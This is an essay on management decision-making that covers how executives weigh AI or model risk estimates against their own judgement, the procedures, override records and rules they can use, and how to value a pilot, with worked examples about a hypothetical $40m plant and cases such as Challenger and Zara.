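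In a vignette experiment, *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (2021), Keding and Meissner presented 150 senior executives with a hypothetical decision about investing in research and development. AI-based advice had a positive effect on the executives' choices and raised their opinion of the decision's quality. They trusted AI-based advice more than advice from people and believed that it came from a more structured process.

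Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, but the investment was hypothetical and had no outcome, so the experiment can't show that the executives relied too much on the advice. Trusting AI advice more than human advice would be sensible if the AI advice were more accurate. But the executives were also more confident in the decision when the advice came from AI, which is worrying. A board may feel more certain about a plant because a model was used, even if nobody has checked the model's record.

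### When people reject a model and when they prefer it

Earlier experiments seem to contradict one another. Dietvorst and colleagues documented "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake discount its forecasts, even though it still outperforms the available human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They also cite work by Jaap Dijkstra in which people preferred a computer system's arguments even after seeing it err.

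*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, could reconcile these findings. Jackson Lu, a co-author interviewed for MIT's *How we really judge AI*, says people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision doesn't need to account for what is unique about the case. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example where people tend to prefer AI. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but that this depended heavily on the context and the study methods.

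The same leaders may therefore accept a model's sales forecasts every month but reject its estimate for a new plant. A sales forecast looks like a routine calculation, but the plant is their project, with its own site, partners and history.

People also resist advice that contradicts their own experience. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes a field study by Liu and colleagues of drivers for a ride-sharing platform that recommended where to find passengers. The drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else. A chief executive who has opened three successful plants, and whose colleagues all favour a fourth, is in much the same situation when a model advises against it. Executives may have followed ChatGPT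 towards optimism about Nvidia so readily because its advice didn't contradict their experience, although nobody in that experiment had a project of their own to defend either.

Leaders may give a model's estimate too little weight more because they are overconfident in their own judgement than because they distrust the model. In a study of fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they doubted the AI. If the same is true of boards, a presentation about how good the model is will address only the smaller cause.

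In a hiring experiment reported in *Management Science*, Dargnies and colleagues gave managers feedback on how well they had picked workers, and the share who handed the decision to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. Explaining how the algorithm worked had little effect. A leadership team could similarly review its own past estimates and outcomes before discussing the model's estimate, which might make it more willing to rely on the model.

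### Giving the model the same weight every time

Leaders should depart from a model when they have useful private information and follow it when they don't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to do something simpler. They form their own prediction, look at the algorithm's and take a weighted average:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × model's estimate

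People keep the weight w about the same across cases, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. Keeping w nearly constant increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

Leaders who always average their own estimate with the model's can trust the model too little in one decision and too much in another. Suppose a company is considering two plants, and the model gives each a 30% chance of success. For the first, the leaders' own estimate of 60% comes from general enthusiasm, so the best estimate is still 30%. They settle on 45%, which is above the 40% needed to break even, and build a plant with an expected loss of $10m. For the second, they have letters of intent like those in the earlier example, which justify an estimate of 71%. Averaging brings this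 down to about 50%. They still build the plant, but they would wrongly reject it if it needed a 60% chance to break even.

A leader who averages the two figures isn't necessarily averse to algorithms or too trusting of them. Taken alone, the first decision would suggest that the leaders ignored the model, and the second that they deferred to it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, reduced their errors by 25% by helping them recognise when they had information the algorithm lacked. A stronger intervention encouraged them to stop averaging their own estimate with the algorithm's and use their private information only to adjust its figure. This reduced errors by 34%. Participants made repeated predictions about products simpler than a factory, but a list of the model's inputs takes almost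 no effort to provide.

Leaders can also go wrong when they and the model agree. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the value of AI advice depends on how much it adds to what a person already knows, and that advice can make decisions worse if people combine it badly with their own information. One such mistake is correlation neglect, treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. For example, leaders may feel more certain when a chatbot agrees with them, even if both relied on the same market study.

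### Does it matter which estimate leaders happen to see?

Two equally good models can give different estimates for the same plant. If one gives 30% and the other 45%, the estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, so the decision might depend on which model the analyst happened to use.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this kind of uncertainty in admissions to a selective American university. They built two models in the same way from slightly different years of past decisions. The models scored applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw only one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random. They did not know which model had produced it, and the screen did not show how uncertain it was.

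Among applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between the models largely did not affect the officers' decisions. However, so few applicants got in that the uncertainty is large relative to the admission rate. The data are compatible both with no effect and with the higher score raising an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

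A less comforting possibility is that the officers paid little attention to either score. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, but the models had learned from the university's past decisions, so this would happen even if the officers never looked at the scores. People who ignore a model avoid its arbitrary errors but also miss out on its information. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university meant the scores mainly to direct their attention. A board that sees one prominent number in a short presentation may react more strongly than the officers did.

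Telling people how confident the AI is had no significant effect on synergy across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. There is still a good reason to give leaders the range. With 6 successes in 20 comparable plants, leaders who see the range of 12% to 54%, and not just the 30% estimate, can tell that the past cases leave the decision open. But they can also cite whichever end of the range supports the view of the plant they already hold. Showing them the estimate from a second, equally defensible model would make the same uncertainty harder to overlook.

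### Writing down an estimate before seeing the model's

The clearest argument for leaders to record their own estimate first is that the model's estimate can otherwise be counted twice. Suppose they would have said 60% on their own, but say 45% after seeing the model's 30%. If the company then averages their 45% with the model's 30%, it gets 37.5% and turns the plant down. If it had averaged their original 60% with the 30%, it would have got 45% and built the plant. The order alone reverses the decision, since nobody's information has changed.

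Experiments provide less direct evidence on whether leaders should record their own estimate before seeing the model's. Tiwari and colleagues found that language models' forecasts added roughly half as much value to an existing forecast when the models had seen it first, but people may respond differently. In the Nvidia experiment, executives made a forecast before consulting ChatGPT, and many still revised it in the wrong direction. Recording an estimate first therefore doesn't protect leaders from bad advice, but it lets them see how far they have moved and ask why.

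Recording only a probability gives leaders two numbers to average, which may even encourage the habit that Balakrishnan and colleagues found. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes instead asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and it doesn't use. The paper proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that when people make random errors, this is more accurate than asking them for a complete forecast. Someone making a complete forecast has to redo the algorithm's work and can make new mistakes in it.

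The two approaches are compatible if the analyst shows leaders the list of the model's inputs but withholds its estimate. Each leader can then write down a probability, any relevant facts missing from the list, and how many percentage points those facts should add to or subtract from an estimate made without them. A leader who writes 60% but can't name a missing fact learns before the discussion that their figure may not rest on anything the model lacks. This method combines findings from separate experiments on smaller decisions, so it is a reasonable guess that it would help a board. It takes each leader perhaps half an hour and can be part of a fuller procedure for the meeting.

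A company can also use the record to repeat Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison on its own decisions. For each one, it can calculate Brier scores for the leaders' first estimate, their revised estimate and the model's estimate. One plant is too few to judge by, but the average scores from fifty store openings or product launches would start to show whether seeing the model's estimate makes managers more accurate, and whether they would do better to use that estimate unchanged.

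## What procedure should a leadership team follow when the two disagree?

A leadership team can follow seven steps when its judgement differs from a model's risk estimate. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from decisions that are smaller and more frequent than building a plant, and some steps rest only on common sense.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on what counts as failure, and by when | Good sense |
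| 2. Have each person record an estimate before seeing anyone else's or the model's | Some evidence, mainly from hiring and forecasting |
| 3. Check whether the break-even probability lies between the estimates | Arithmetic |
| 4. Trace the gap to its source | Some evidence, from bail judges and demand forecasts |
| 5. Get a third estimate from someone who has seen neither of the others | Good evidence for combining forecasts, but little from one-off decisions |
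| 6. Decide, under a rule that the team chose beforehand | Good sense |
| 7. Write down the reasons and review them later | Some evidence, from retail |

### Applying the steps to the plant

The company first defines success as a return of $100m within five years of opening, and the analyst confirms that the model's 30% estimate uses this definition. Five leaders then write down their own estimates before seeing the model's, because people who see advice first may shift towards it. They write 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75%, which average 60%. The finance director, who wrote 45%, might have kept quiet in an open discussion after hearing the chief executive's 75%.

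The break-even probability of 40% lies between the model's 30% and the leaders' 60%, so the team goes on to the next step.

The leaders give their own figure for each of the model's two parts, opening on time and finding enough demand, to see where the gap comes from.

| Whose estimates | Opens on time | Enough demand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| The leaders' | 80% | 75% | 60% |
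| The leaders' on timing, the model's on demand | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| The model's on timing, the leaders' on demand | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |

The plant still clears 40% if the leaders are right only about timing, but not if they are right only about demand. The team should therefore spend most of its effort on timing.

It asks a construction specialist from outside the company for a third estimate. The specialist sees the schedule and the staffing plan but neither of the existing figures, and puts the chance of opening on time at 70%. The team agreed beforehand to use this number, because the model's 50% assumes ordinary staffing and the leaders' 80% is a judgement of their own plan. Meanwhile, the analyst reads the customers' letters of intent, finds that they aren't binding, and raises the chance of enough demand only from 60% to 65%. The plant's chance of success is now

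0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455

which gives an expected value of $5.5m. If moving the best engineers costs the company's other projects $3m, then $2.5m remains. That is a thin margin on a $40m investment, and it disappears if the true chance of opening on time is 66%. The leaders could reasonably build the plant or run a pilot first. Either way, they know that the decision depends on a few percentage points of construction risk, and they can write that down as their reason.

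### Rating the parts before judging the whole

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Kahneman, Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a more formal way to split up a decision. In their Mediating Assessments Protocol, a team chooses a handful of key attributes in advance, rates each one separately on the facts, and discusses the overall decision only when all the ratings are complete. For an acquisition, the attributes might include cost savings and the quality of the other company's managers. The analysts end each chapter of their report by rating how strongly its evidence supports or weakens the case for the deal, regardless of the topic's importance. Board members review each rating, first individually and then as a group. They discuss the deal as a whole earlier only if a decisive fact emerges, such as accounting fraud.

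It makes sense to reveal the model's estimate only after the directors have rated each chapter, because an early impression can influence every later rating. Investors who have just watched an impressive product demonstration may also rate the company's founders too highly. Similarly, a director who hears "30%" at the start of the meeting may find weaknesses in every chapter.

Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, replaced interviewers' overall impressions of recruits with separate scores for six traits. A simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had, and combining that average with an intuitive judgement that interviewers made after scoring gave the best predictions. Evidence on strategic decisions is much thinner. One venture capital firm that adopted the method believed it had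 made several better investments, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review, measuring the effect would take years.

The protocol doesn't use the average that worked so well in the army. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise boards against giving each attribute a fixed weight, partly because executives reject such formulas and partly because attributes can interact. A board could still calculate the simple average and compare it with the final vote. The board couldn't tell from either one whether the plant's chance of success is 35% or 45%, so it would also need probabilities for the separate parts.

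Klein's premortem is quicker. Before a team commits to a project, its members imagine that it has failed badly. Each spends a few minutes writing down why, and then they share their reasons. This lets someone who might otherwise seem disloyal for doubting the plant help the team by explaining why it failed. In a joint McKinsey Quarterly interview with Klein, Kahneman said the technique takes little effort and is useful, but guessed that it would usually lead a team to improve a plan rather than abandon it.

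A premortem is better for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. If three of the five leaders write that the largest customer never signed, the team has found a weak assumption behind its 60% estimate. But people asked to imagine a failure can list many causes for almost any project, so a long list is weak evidence that the project will fail.

### Asking employees to bet

A company can get a third estimate from an internal prediction market, in which employees trade shares in future events, usually with artificial money. If a share pays $1 when the plant opens on time and nothing otherwise, a price of 35 cents implies about a 35% chance that it will open on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. Ford's market forecasts of weekly vehicle sales had about 25% less squared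 error than its expert's forecasts, although with only 78 forecasts the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Koch's markets were well calibrated with only 57 traders, so a market doesn't have to be large, but those traders mostly bet on events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections.

Employees who bet on their own company's projects were less reliable. In Google's markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, bets on success were priced about 24 percentage points too high, after adjusting for other pricing errors. Project members and their friends were especially likely to bet on good outcomes. A market on the plant's opening date might therefore reflect the leaders' optimism rather than provide a check on it. The bias at Google largely disappeared over two and a half years as traders gained experience, but a company that sets up a market for a single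 decision won't have that long.

A market also needs questions that resolve fairly soon. Most employees won't care about a bet on the plant's returns in five years, but they could bet on whether the largest customer will sign by June. If the plan is confidential, the company can restrict the market to a small group of employees with relevant knowledge, as Koch did.

Leaders may not welcome a prediction market's forecast, though some act on it. At Google, traders bet heavily against the company filling a senior post that it had failed to fill for six quarters. An executive joked about the harsh betting at a company meeting, and management changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management asked for markets to be closed or limited after the markets forecast problems with projects. Dan Schwarz, who built a later market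 at Google, tried to use it to improve forecasts of the company's computing needs. He recalls in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that most of the managers accepted that it would be more accurate, but they had stronger incentives to make the forecasting process transparent and adjustable. It would help if leaders agreed before trading starts how they will respond to a low price.

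### Rules for deciding when the gap remains

If the third estimate doesn't resolve the disagreement, the company needs a rule for how much the model's estimate should count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, treats a calculated risk as one consideration among several. A 1999 white paper that the NRC quotes describes this "risk-informed" approach as using risk calculations together with engineering analysis and judgement.

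A nuclear reactor's operator may use a risk calculation to support a request to change something its licence depends on. Lecture notes by Kadak (2008) list five principles for such changes: comply with existing regulations, keep several layers of protection in case one fails, maintain safety margins, increase the calculated risk by no more than a small amount, and monitor what happens afterwards. Under the guidance of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators should address every principle, so a low calculated risk doesn't excuse them from the rest. This makes sense because the calculation may omit a type of accident that nobody thought of, and extra layers and margins offer some protection against it.

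For the plant, the company could require an estimated chance of success above 40%, enough cash to survive losing the whole $40m, and at least two major customers. If leaders persuaded the analyst to raise the estimate to 48%, the other two conditions would still apply. This approach suits decisions where a single failure would be intolerable, but it rejects some good investments. For example, the company would turn down a plant with a 70% chance of success and an expected value of $30m if the plant had only one major customer.

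Cricket has a different kind of rule, for close cases. A batter can be out if the ball hits their leg when it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three wooden posts behind them. The umpire judges where the ball would have gone, and the players can ask for a review by a system that projects its path. If the projected path misses the stumps, the batter is not out. If at least half the ball would have hit them, the batter is out. If less than half would have hit, the result is "umpire's call", and the umpire's original decision stands. The executive Agamjeet Dang wrote in *AI in the boardroom* (2026) that boards have adopted the technology's projections but dropped this allowance for doubt.

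A company could let the leaders' decision stand whenever the model's estimate is within 15 percentage points of break-even. The leaders could then build the plant with the model's estimate at 30%, but not if it had been 20%. With a margin of 5 points, they couldn't build it at 30% either. Because the margin can determine the decision, the company should set it before anyone sees the estimate, ideally based on the size of the model's past errors.

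The analogy with cricket is imperfect because umpires are neutral and decide before seeing the projection, whereas leaders often proposed the project themselves. A wide margin for an inaccurate model would also give leaders a reason not to improve it. A company can reduce both problems by having someone with no stake in the plant set the margin and decide close cases.

### Who has to prove their case: the Challenger launch

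On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

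A safety officer had calculated a base rate from nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might reduce it to slightly below 1 in 100. He doubled these rates to get the risk per shuttle flight, since each shuttle had two boosters. NASA officials objected that the figures came from uncrewed rockets, and that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why management's estimate then differed so much from the engineers' judgement.

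NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss per 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%.

The booster base rate of 1 in 50 was too high. The 135 flights used 270 boosters, and one failed catastrophically, whereas that rate would have meant about five failures. NASA's redesign of the joint after the Challenger accident probably helped. Management was therefore right that the shuttle's boosters were safer than the average rocket, but its adjustment from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000, which divided the risk by 2,000, was far too large.

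Officials had also drawn the wrong lesson from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings, but the shuttles had returned safely, so officials judged the damage acceptable. In one case, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and they called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion was a warning that the joint wasn't working as designed. Officials were also overconfident in a model, a formula they used to predict erosion. Some of the data points behind it lay at twice or half the predicted value.

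On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't prove this because there had been so few cold launches to learn from.

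The records contained stronger evidence than the people at the meeting considered. The commission found signs of O-ring damage on all four flights launched below 65°F (18°C), but on only 3 of 20 warmer flights. The participants had compared temperatures only among the damaged flights, which hid the pattern. Leaders make the same mistake if they count letters of intent only among the plants that succeeded.

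When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has to prove their case loses, so a team should assign the burden of proof before the argument starts. It usually makes sense to place it on the people who want the step that is harder to reverse. NASA could have waited for a warmer day with only modest consequences. If the estimate for the plant stays close to 40%, the company can wait until the plant's supporters produce better evidence. But waiting can be irreversible too, for example if a competitor is about to buy the only suitable site. The opponents of building should then have to show that losing the site is better than building.

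### Keeping a record of overrides

After each decision, the team should record the estimates, the break-even probability, what it decided and why, and when someone will check the outcome. It should include decisions that followed the model and projects it turned down, because a record of overrides alone can't show whether overriding the model works better than following it. The team should word its reasons carefully, since they may have legal weight.

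Recording the reason for an override matters because some overrides work better than others. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports field data from a large retailer, where managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding the model when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Overrides could do harm when managers were responding to pressure from stakeholders or to misaligned incentives. A company can tell these cases apart later only if managers wrote down a reason such as "no past sales in this country" or "the sales director insisted".

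People also need to be able to interpret the feedback. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the clothing retailer Zara, which introduced software that recommended prices for its end-of-season sales. The software had raised sale revenue by 5.8% in a pilot, but during the winter 2010 sales, managers of franchised stores followed only 46.4% of its recommendations. Across all stores, the median recommendation was to keep the previous week's price, while the median decision by managers was to cut it by about 20%. Managers seemed to be trying to sell all the stock out of habit, even though their pay depended on revenue.

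Zara first added its main revenue measure to the software's display, which had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. A year later, it added each manager's own result for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of company-owned stores. It rose by 15.3 points among those who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since people with unusually high or low figures in one season tend to move back towards the average in the next. Zara also changed the display for everyone at once, so the study provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

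A leadership team could compare its Brier score with the model's and with its own from the previous year. Encouraging leaders to follow the model more often is worthwhile only if there is evidence that doing so improves results. Zara's pilot showed that the recommendations increased revenue, and IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that the more often managers departed from them, the less they earned. A company that has never tested its model would be teaching its leaders to obey it without knowing whether it helps.

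### How much procedure a decision needs

Members of the venture capital firm that adopted the Mediating Assessments Protocol said it saved them time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, although people may be inclined to defend a method they have chosen. For the plant, the seven steps might take three weeks and cost $100,000 in staff time and fees. If the model is right, building the plant loses $10m on average, so the procedure pays for itself if it prevents one such mistake in every 100 uses. Delay can also cost money, so the team should set a deadline at the start.

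Most decisions don't need the full procedure. A manager who wants to try a new supplier for a month can look at the model's estimate, choose and write one line in the record. A warehouse lease that the company can cancel after a year might justify the first three steps, which take about an hour, and the team can stop there if every estimate is on the same side of break-even. The full procedure makes sense when the stakes are large, leaving would be expensive and the estimates fall on opposite sides of break-even. The company should define these categories in advance so that leaders in a hurry can't classify their own projects as small. For example, it could require all seven steps for any investment above $10m if it could recover less than half the money.

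Sometimes the leaders have little time, such as when a seller's offer expires on Friday. In half an hour, they can still write down separate estimates and compare them with the break-even probability. They can also ask the seller for another week.

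## When should an organisation run a trial before deciding?

Before committing $40m to a plant, the company could install one small production line and sell the output to customers for a few months. This would be a pilot, a limited version of an initiative that an organisation runs to learn whether to go ahead with the full version. A pilot takes money and time, which are wasted if the company would make the same decision whatever the result. Pilots still appeal to divided leadership teams because they seem cautious and postpone the argument.

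### What information is worth

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard published a method for putting a price on information. In his example, a construction company is bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid. Howard calculated the company's expected profit with and without knowing this figure before it bids. The difference is the value of the information, and the company should pay no more than that for it.

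The same calculation works for imperfect information, such as the result of a pilot:

value of information = expected value of deciding after the result − expected value of deciding now

If every possible trial result would lead to the same decision, the expected value of deciding with the result equals the expected value of deciding without it, so the information is worth nothing for that decision.

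A pilot can't be worth more than knowing for certain whether the plant would succeed. On the model's estimate, a company with that knowledge would build the plant 30% of the time and gain $60m, for an average of $18m. Without it, the company would turn the plant down and gain nothing, so certainty is worth $18m. On the leaders' 60% estimate, certainty would bring an average of $36m, compared with $20m for building now, so it is worth $16m. The company could therefore reject a $20m pilot without further analysis.

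### A strong pilot and a weak one

Suppose a pilot costs $3m. It gives a good result in 80% of cases where the full plant would succeed and in 30% of cases where it would fail. Starting from the model's estimate, the chance of a good result is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

Plants that would succeed account for 0.24 of the 0.45 probability of a good result, so the chance of success after a good result is 0.24/0.45, or 53%. A weaker pilot might give a good result in 60% of the cases where the plant would succeed and in 40% of those where it would fail. The table shows how each result would change the two estimates.

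| Result | Model's 30% becomes | Leaders' 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pilot, good result | 53% | 80% |
| Strong pilot, bad result | 11% | 30% |
| Weak pilot, good result | 39% | 69% |
| Weak pilot, bad result | 22% | 50% |

The strong pilot settles the decision because both estimates end up above the 40% break-even probability after a good result and below it after a bad one. They are still 27 points apart after a good result, but the company no longer has to resolve that gap to decide.

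By the model's estimate, the pilot has a 45% chance of a good result, after which the plant would be worth $13.3m. Running the pilot is therefore worth $6m on average, or $3m after paying for it, while stopping now is worth nothing. The leaders put the chance of a good result at 60% and the plant's value after one at $40m. By their estimate, running the pilot is worth $24m on average, or $21m after paying for it, compared with $20m for going ahead at once. Both sides can therefore accept the pilot without changing their estimates of the odds.

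The leaders gain only $1m, though. They benefit only if the pilot gives a bad result, which has a 40% chance of happening and would save them from building a plant with an expected loss of $10m. If the pilot cost more than $4m, building immediately would be better by their own estimate, while the model's estimate would justify paying up to $6m.

The weak pilot isn't worth paying for, even at $100,000, because it can't change either side's decision. A good result would raise the model's estimate only to 39%, just short of break-even, and a bad result would lower the leaders' estimate only to 50%, which is still above it.

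Each side also has reason to expect that a pilot will move the other's estimate towards its own. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under fairly general conditions, someone who updates beliefs correctly expects a more informative test to bring another person's estimate closer to their own. Someone who believes the model's 30% expects the strong pilot to lower the leaders' estimate from 60% to 52.5% on average. The leaders expect it to raise the model's estimate from 30% to about 36%. With the weak pilot, someone who believes the 30% expects the leaders' estimate to fall by only about one percentage point.

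This result assumes that both sides agree on how the test behaves, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes explicit. Leaders may dismiss a bad result by saying that the pilot was too small to mean anything. This is much harder to do if they have already agreed to the 80% and 30% figures.

### How to design a pilot that can change the decision

Before the company pays for a pilot, each side should write down what it would do after each result. The pilot is worth considering if a good result would persuade the people who want to stop and a bad result would persuade the people who want to go ahead.

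An organisation can test this numerically with likelihood ratios. As calculated earlier, a good result needs a ratio of at least 1.56 to raise the model's estimate to 40%, and a bad result needs a ratio of at most 0.44 to lower the leaders' estimate to 40%. The strong pilot meets both thresholds, with ratios of 2.67 and 0.29, but the weak pilot meets neither, with ratios of 1.5 and 0.67.

Some pilots can change the decision in only one direction. Suppose the company sets a sales target so demanding that only 40% of plants that would succeed could meet it, as could 10% of those that would fail. A good result would raise the model's estimate of success to 63%, but a bad one would leave the leaders' estimate at 50%. The pilot could get the plant built but couldn't stop it, because the leaders could reasonably expect even a good plant to miss the target.

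The strong pilot can change the decision only for someone whose starting estimate is between 20% and 70%. It is worth its $3m cost only if that estimate is between 25% and 62.5%, so the leaders' 60% is just inside the range. The chief executive, who wrote down 75% in the earlier example, would still be at 46% after a bad result and would make the same decision. If the chief executive has the final say, the company should either find a stronger test or skip the pilot.

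The pilot is most valuable when the estimate is close to break-even. After checking its reasons, the leadership team arrived at an estimate of 45.5%, which gave the plant an expected value of $5.5m. At that estimate, the strong pilot is worth $9.8m before its cost, which is more than the plant's expected value.

A pilot also has to test whatever the two sides disagree about. In the plant decision, they disagreed mostly about the chance of opening on time. If the company rented a finished production line instead of installing one, it would learn about demand but nothing about construction. Even if that pilot confirmed the leaders' view of demand, the model's estimate would rise only to 37.5%, still below break-even.

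The company rarely knows a pilot's accuracy as precisely as it does in these examples. If it has run similar pilots before, it can check how many of the projects that later failed had done well in the pilot. Otherwise, the two sides have to agree on a guess and see how much the pilot's value depends on it. If 50% of the plants that would fail did well in the pilot, instead of 30%, a good result would raise the model's estimate only to 41%. On that estimate, the pilot would be worth $0.4m, far less than it costs.

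### Committing money in stages

A pilot is the simplest way to avoid committing all the money at once. Three well-known management methods extend this idea, each in a different way.

A real option is a small investment that gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger one later. The $3m pilot is a real option on the $40m plant. Because the company can walk away after a bad result, it keeps most of the possible gains while avoiding many of the losses. Greater uncertainty can therefore make an option more valuable. Suppose a successful plant is equally likely to return $60m or $140m, and the pilot also reveals which. The average return is still $100m, but the pilot's value, using the model's estimate, rises from $6m to $7.8m because the company would build only for the larger return.

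If a competitor might buy the site during the pilot, the company could also pay the landowner $0.5m for an option to buy it at an agreed price. The leaders' estimate of the expected value would fall from $21m to $20.5m, still slightly better than building at once. But the option is worth buying only if the company would be willing to cancel the plant after spending $3m. If it wouldn't, the pilot only adds to the cost.

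In stage-gate reviews, a company divides a project into stages, and senior managers decide at the "gate" between stages whether to fund the next one. The project stops by default unless they approve more money. For the plant, the stages could be a permit application, the pilot and then full construction. If there is a 10% chance that the authorities will refuse the permit, applying before the pilot saves an average of $0.3m, because the company would not run the pilot after a refusal.

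Rita McGrath, a management scholar, advises companies using discovery-driven planning to define what success would look like three to five years ahead, then work backwards through a "reverse income statement" showing what would have to be true to get there. If a plant earns $200 on each unit, it must sell 100,000 units a year to return $100m in five years. If it can sell that many only when one large customer signs, the company can ask that customer for a binding order before spending $3m on a pilot.

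The company then ranks its assumptions, putting near the top those that could end the project and those it can test cheaply. A summary on McGrath's website suggests combining this with stage-gate reviews. The first page of the documents for each gate would give the minimum acceptable revenue, income and cash flow, and the second would list the assumptions behind them. Managers could then see whether a project had tested its most dangerous assumption or only the easy ones.

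*Discovery-Driven Planning*, McGrath and MacMillan's original 1995 article, describes large losses at companies entering unfamiliar territory. Disney's European theme park had lost more than $1bn by 1994, and FedEx spent $600m on a fax service called Zapmail before dropping it. These examples show how expensive untested assumptions can be. They don't establish that discovery-driven planning would have found the bad assumptions in time, because such assumptions are easy to find once a project has failed.

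*Putting Discovery Driven Planning to Work* (Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan, 2008) defines success as the most useful learning for the least spending. Howard's test is stricter, because it counts learning as useful only if it could change the decision. Even if a pilot would teach a team a great deal about its customers, the team should not count that as a reason to run it unless the learning meets this test.

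### Randomised trials with entrepreneurs

The best evidence on testing assumptions in business comes from start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines four randomised trials involving 759 firms: two in Milan (116 and 250 firms), one in Turin (132) and one in London (261). All the firms received free training in the same business tools, including interviews, surveys and experiments. Only the treatment group learned to state a theory of why their business should work, derive hypotheses from it and use the tools to test them. Novelli and Spina (2021) describe what appears to be the London trial, which had only 21 hours of teaching over seven sessions.

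An entrepreneur who sold consumer electronics in London theorised that customers cared about solving a specific problem and not about technical details. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products. The ones advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards came to make up a third of his business.

Across the four trials, 34% of firms abandoned their projects while the researchers were following them. The training raised the probability of abandoning a project by 9.8 percentage points, and firms in the treatment group stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that stating a theory made entrepreneurs more aware of how it could be wrong, so they wanted stronger evidence before continuing. A company would hope for the same effect from a pilot, provided the abandoned projects were bad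 ones, which is hard to confirm because nobody can observe what they would have earned.

Revenue is a more direct measure of success. Firms in the treatment group earned €6,999 more on average (p = 0.030), a large difference compared with the average of €15,753 for all firms. But many firms earned nothing, and one earned almost €1.5m, which alone raised its group's average by about €3,900. The treatment group earned more in all four trials, although the difference was statistically significant only in Turin. The researchers followed firms for at most 16 months, and only nine in London, so the trials provide little evidence about long-term success.

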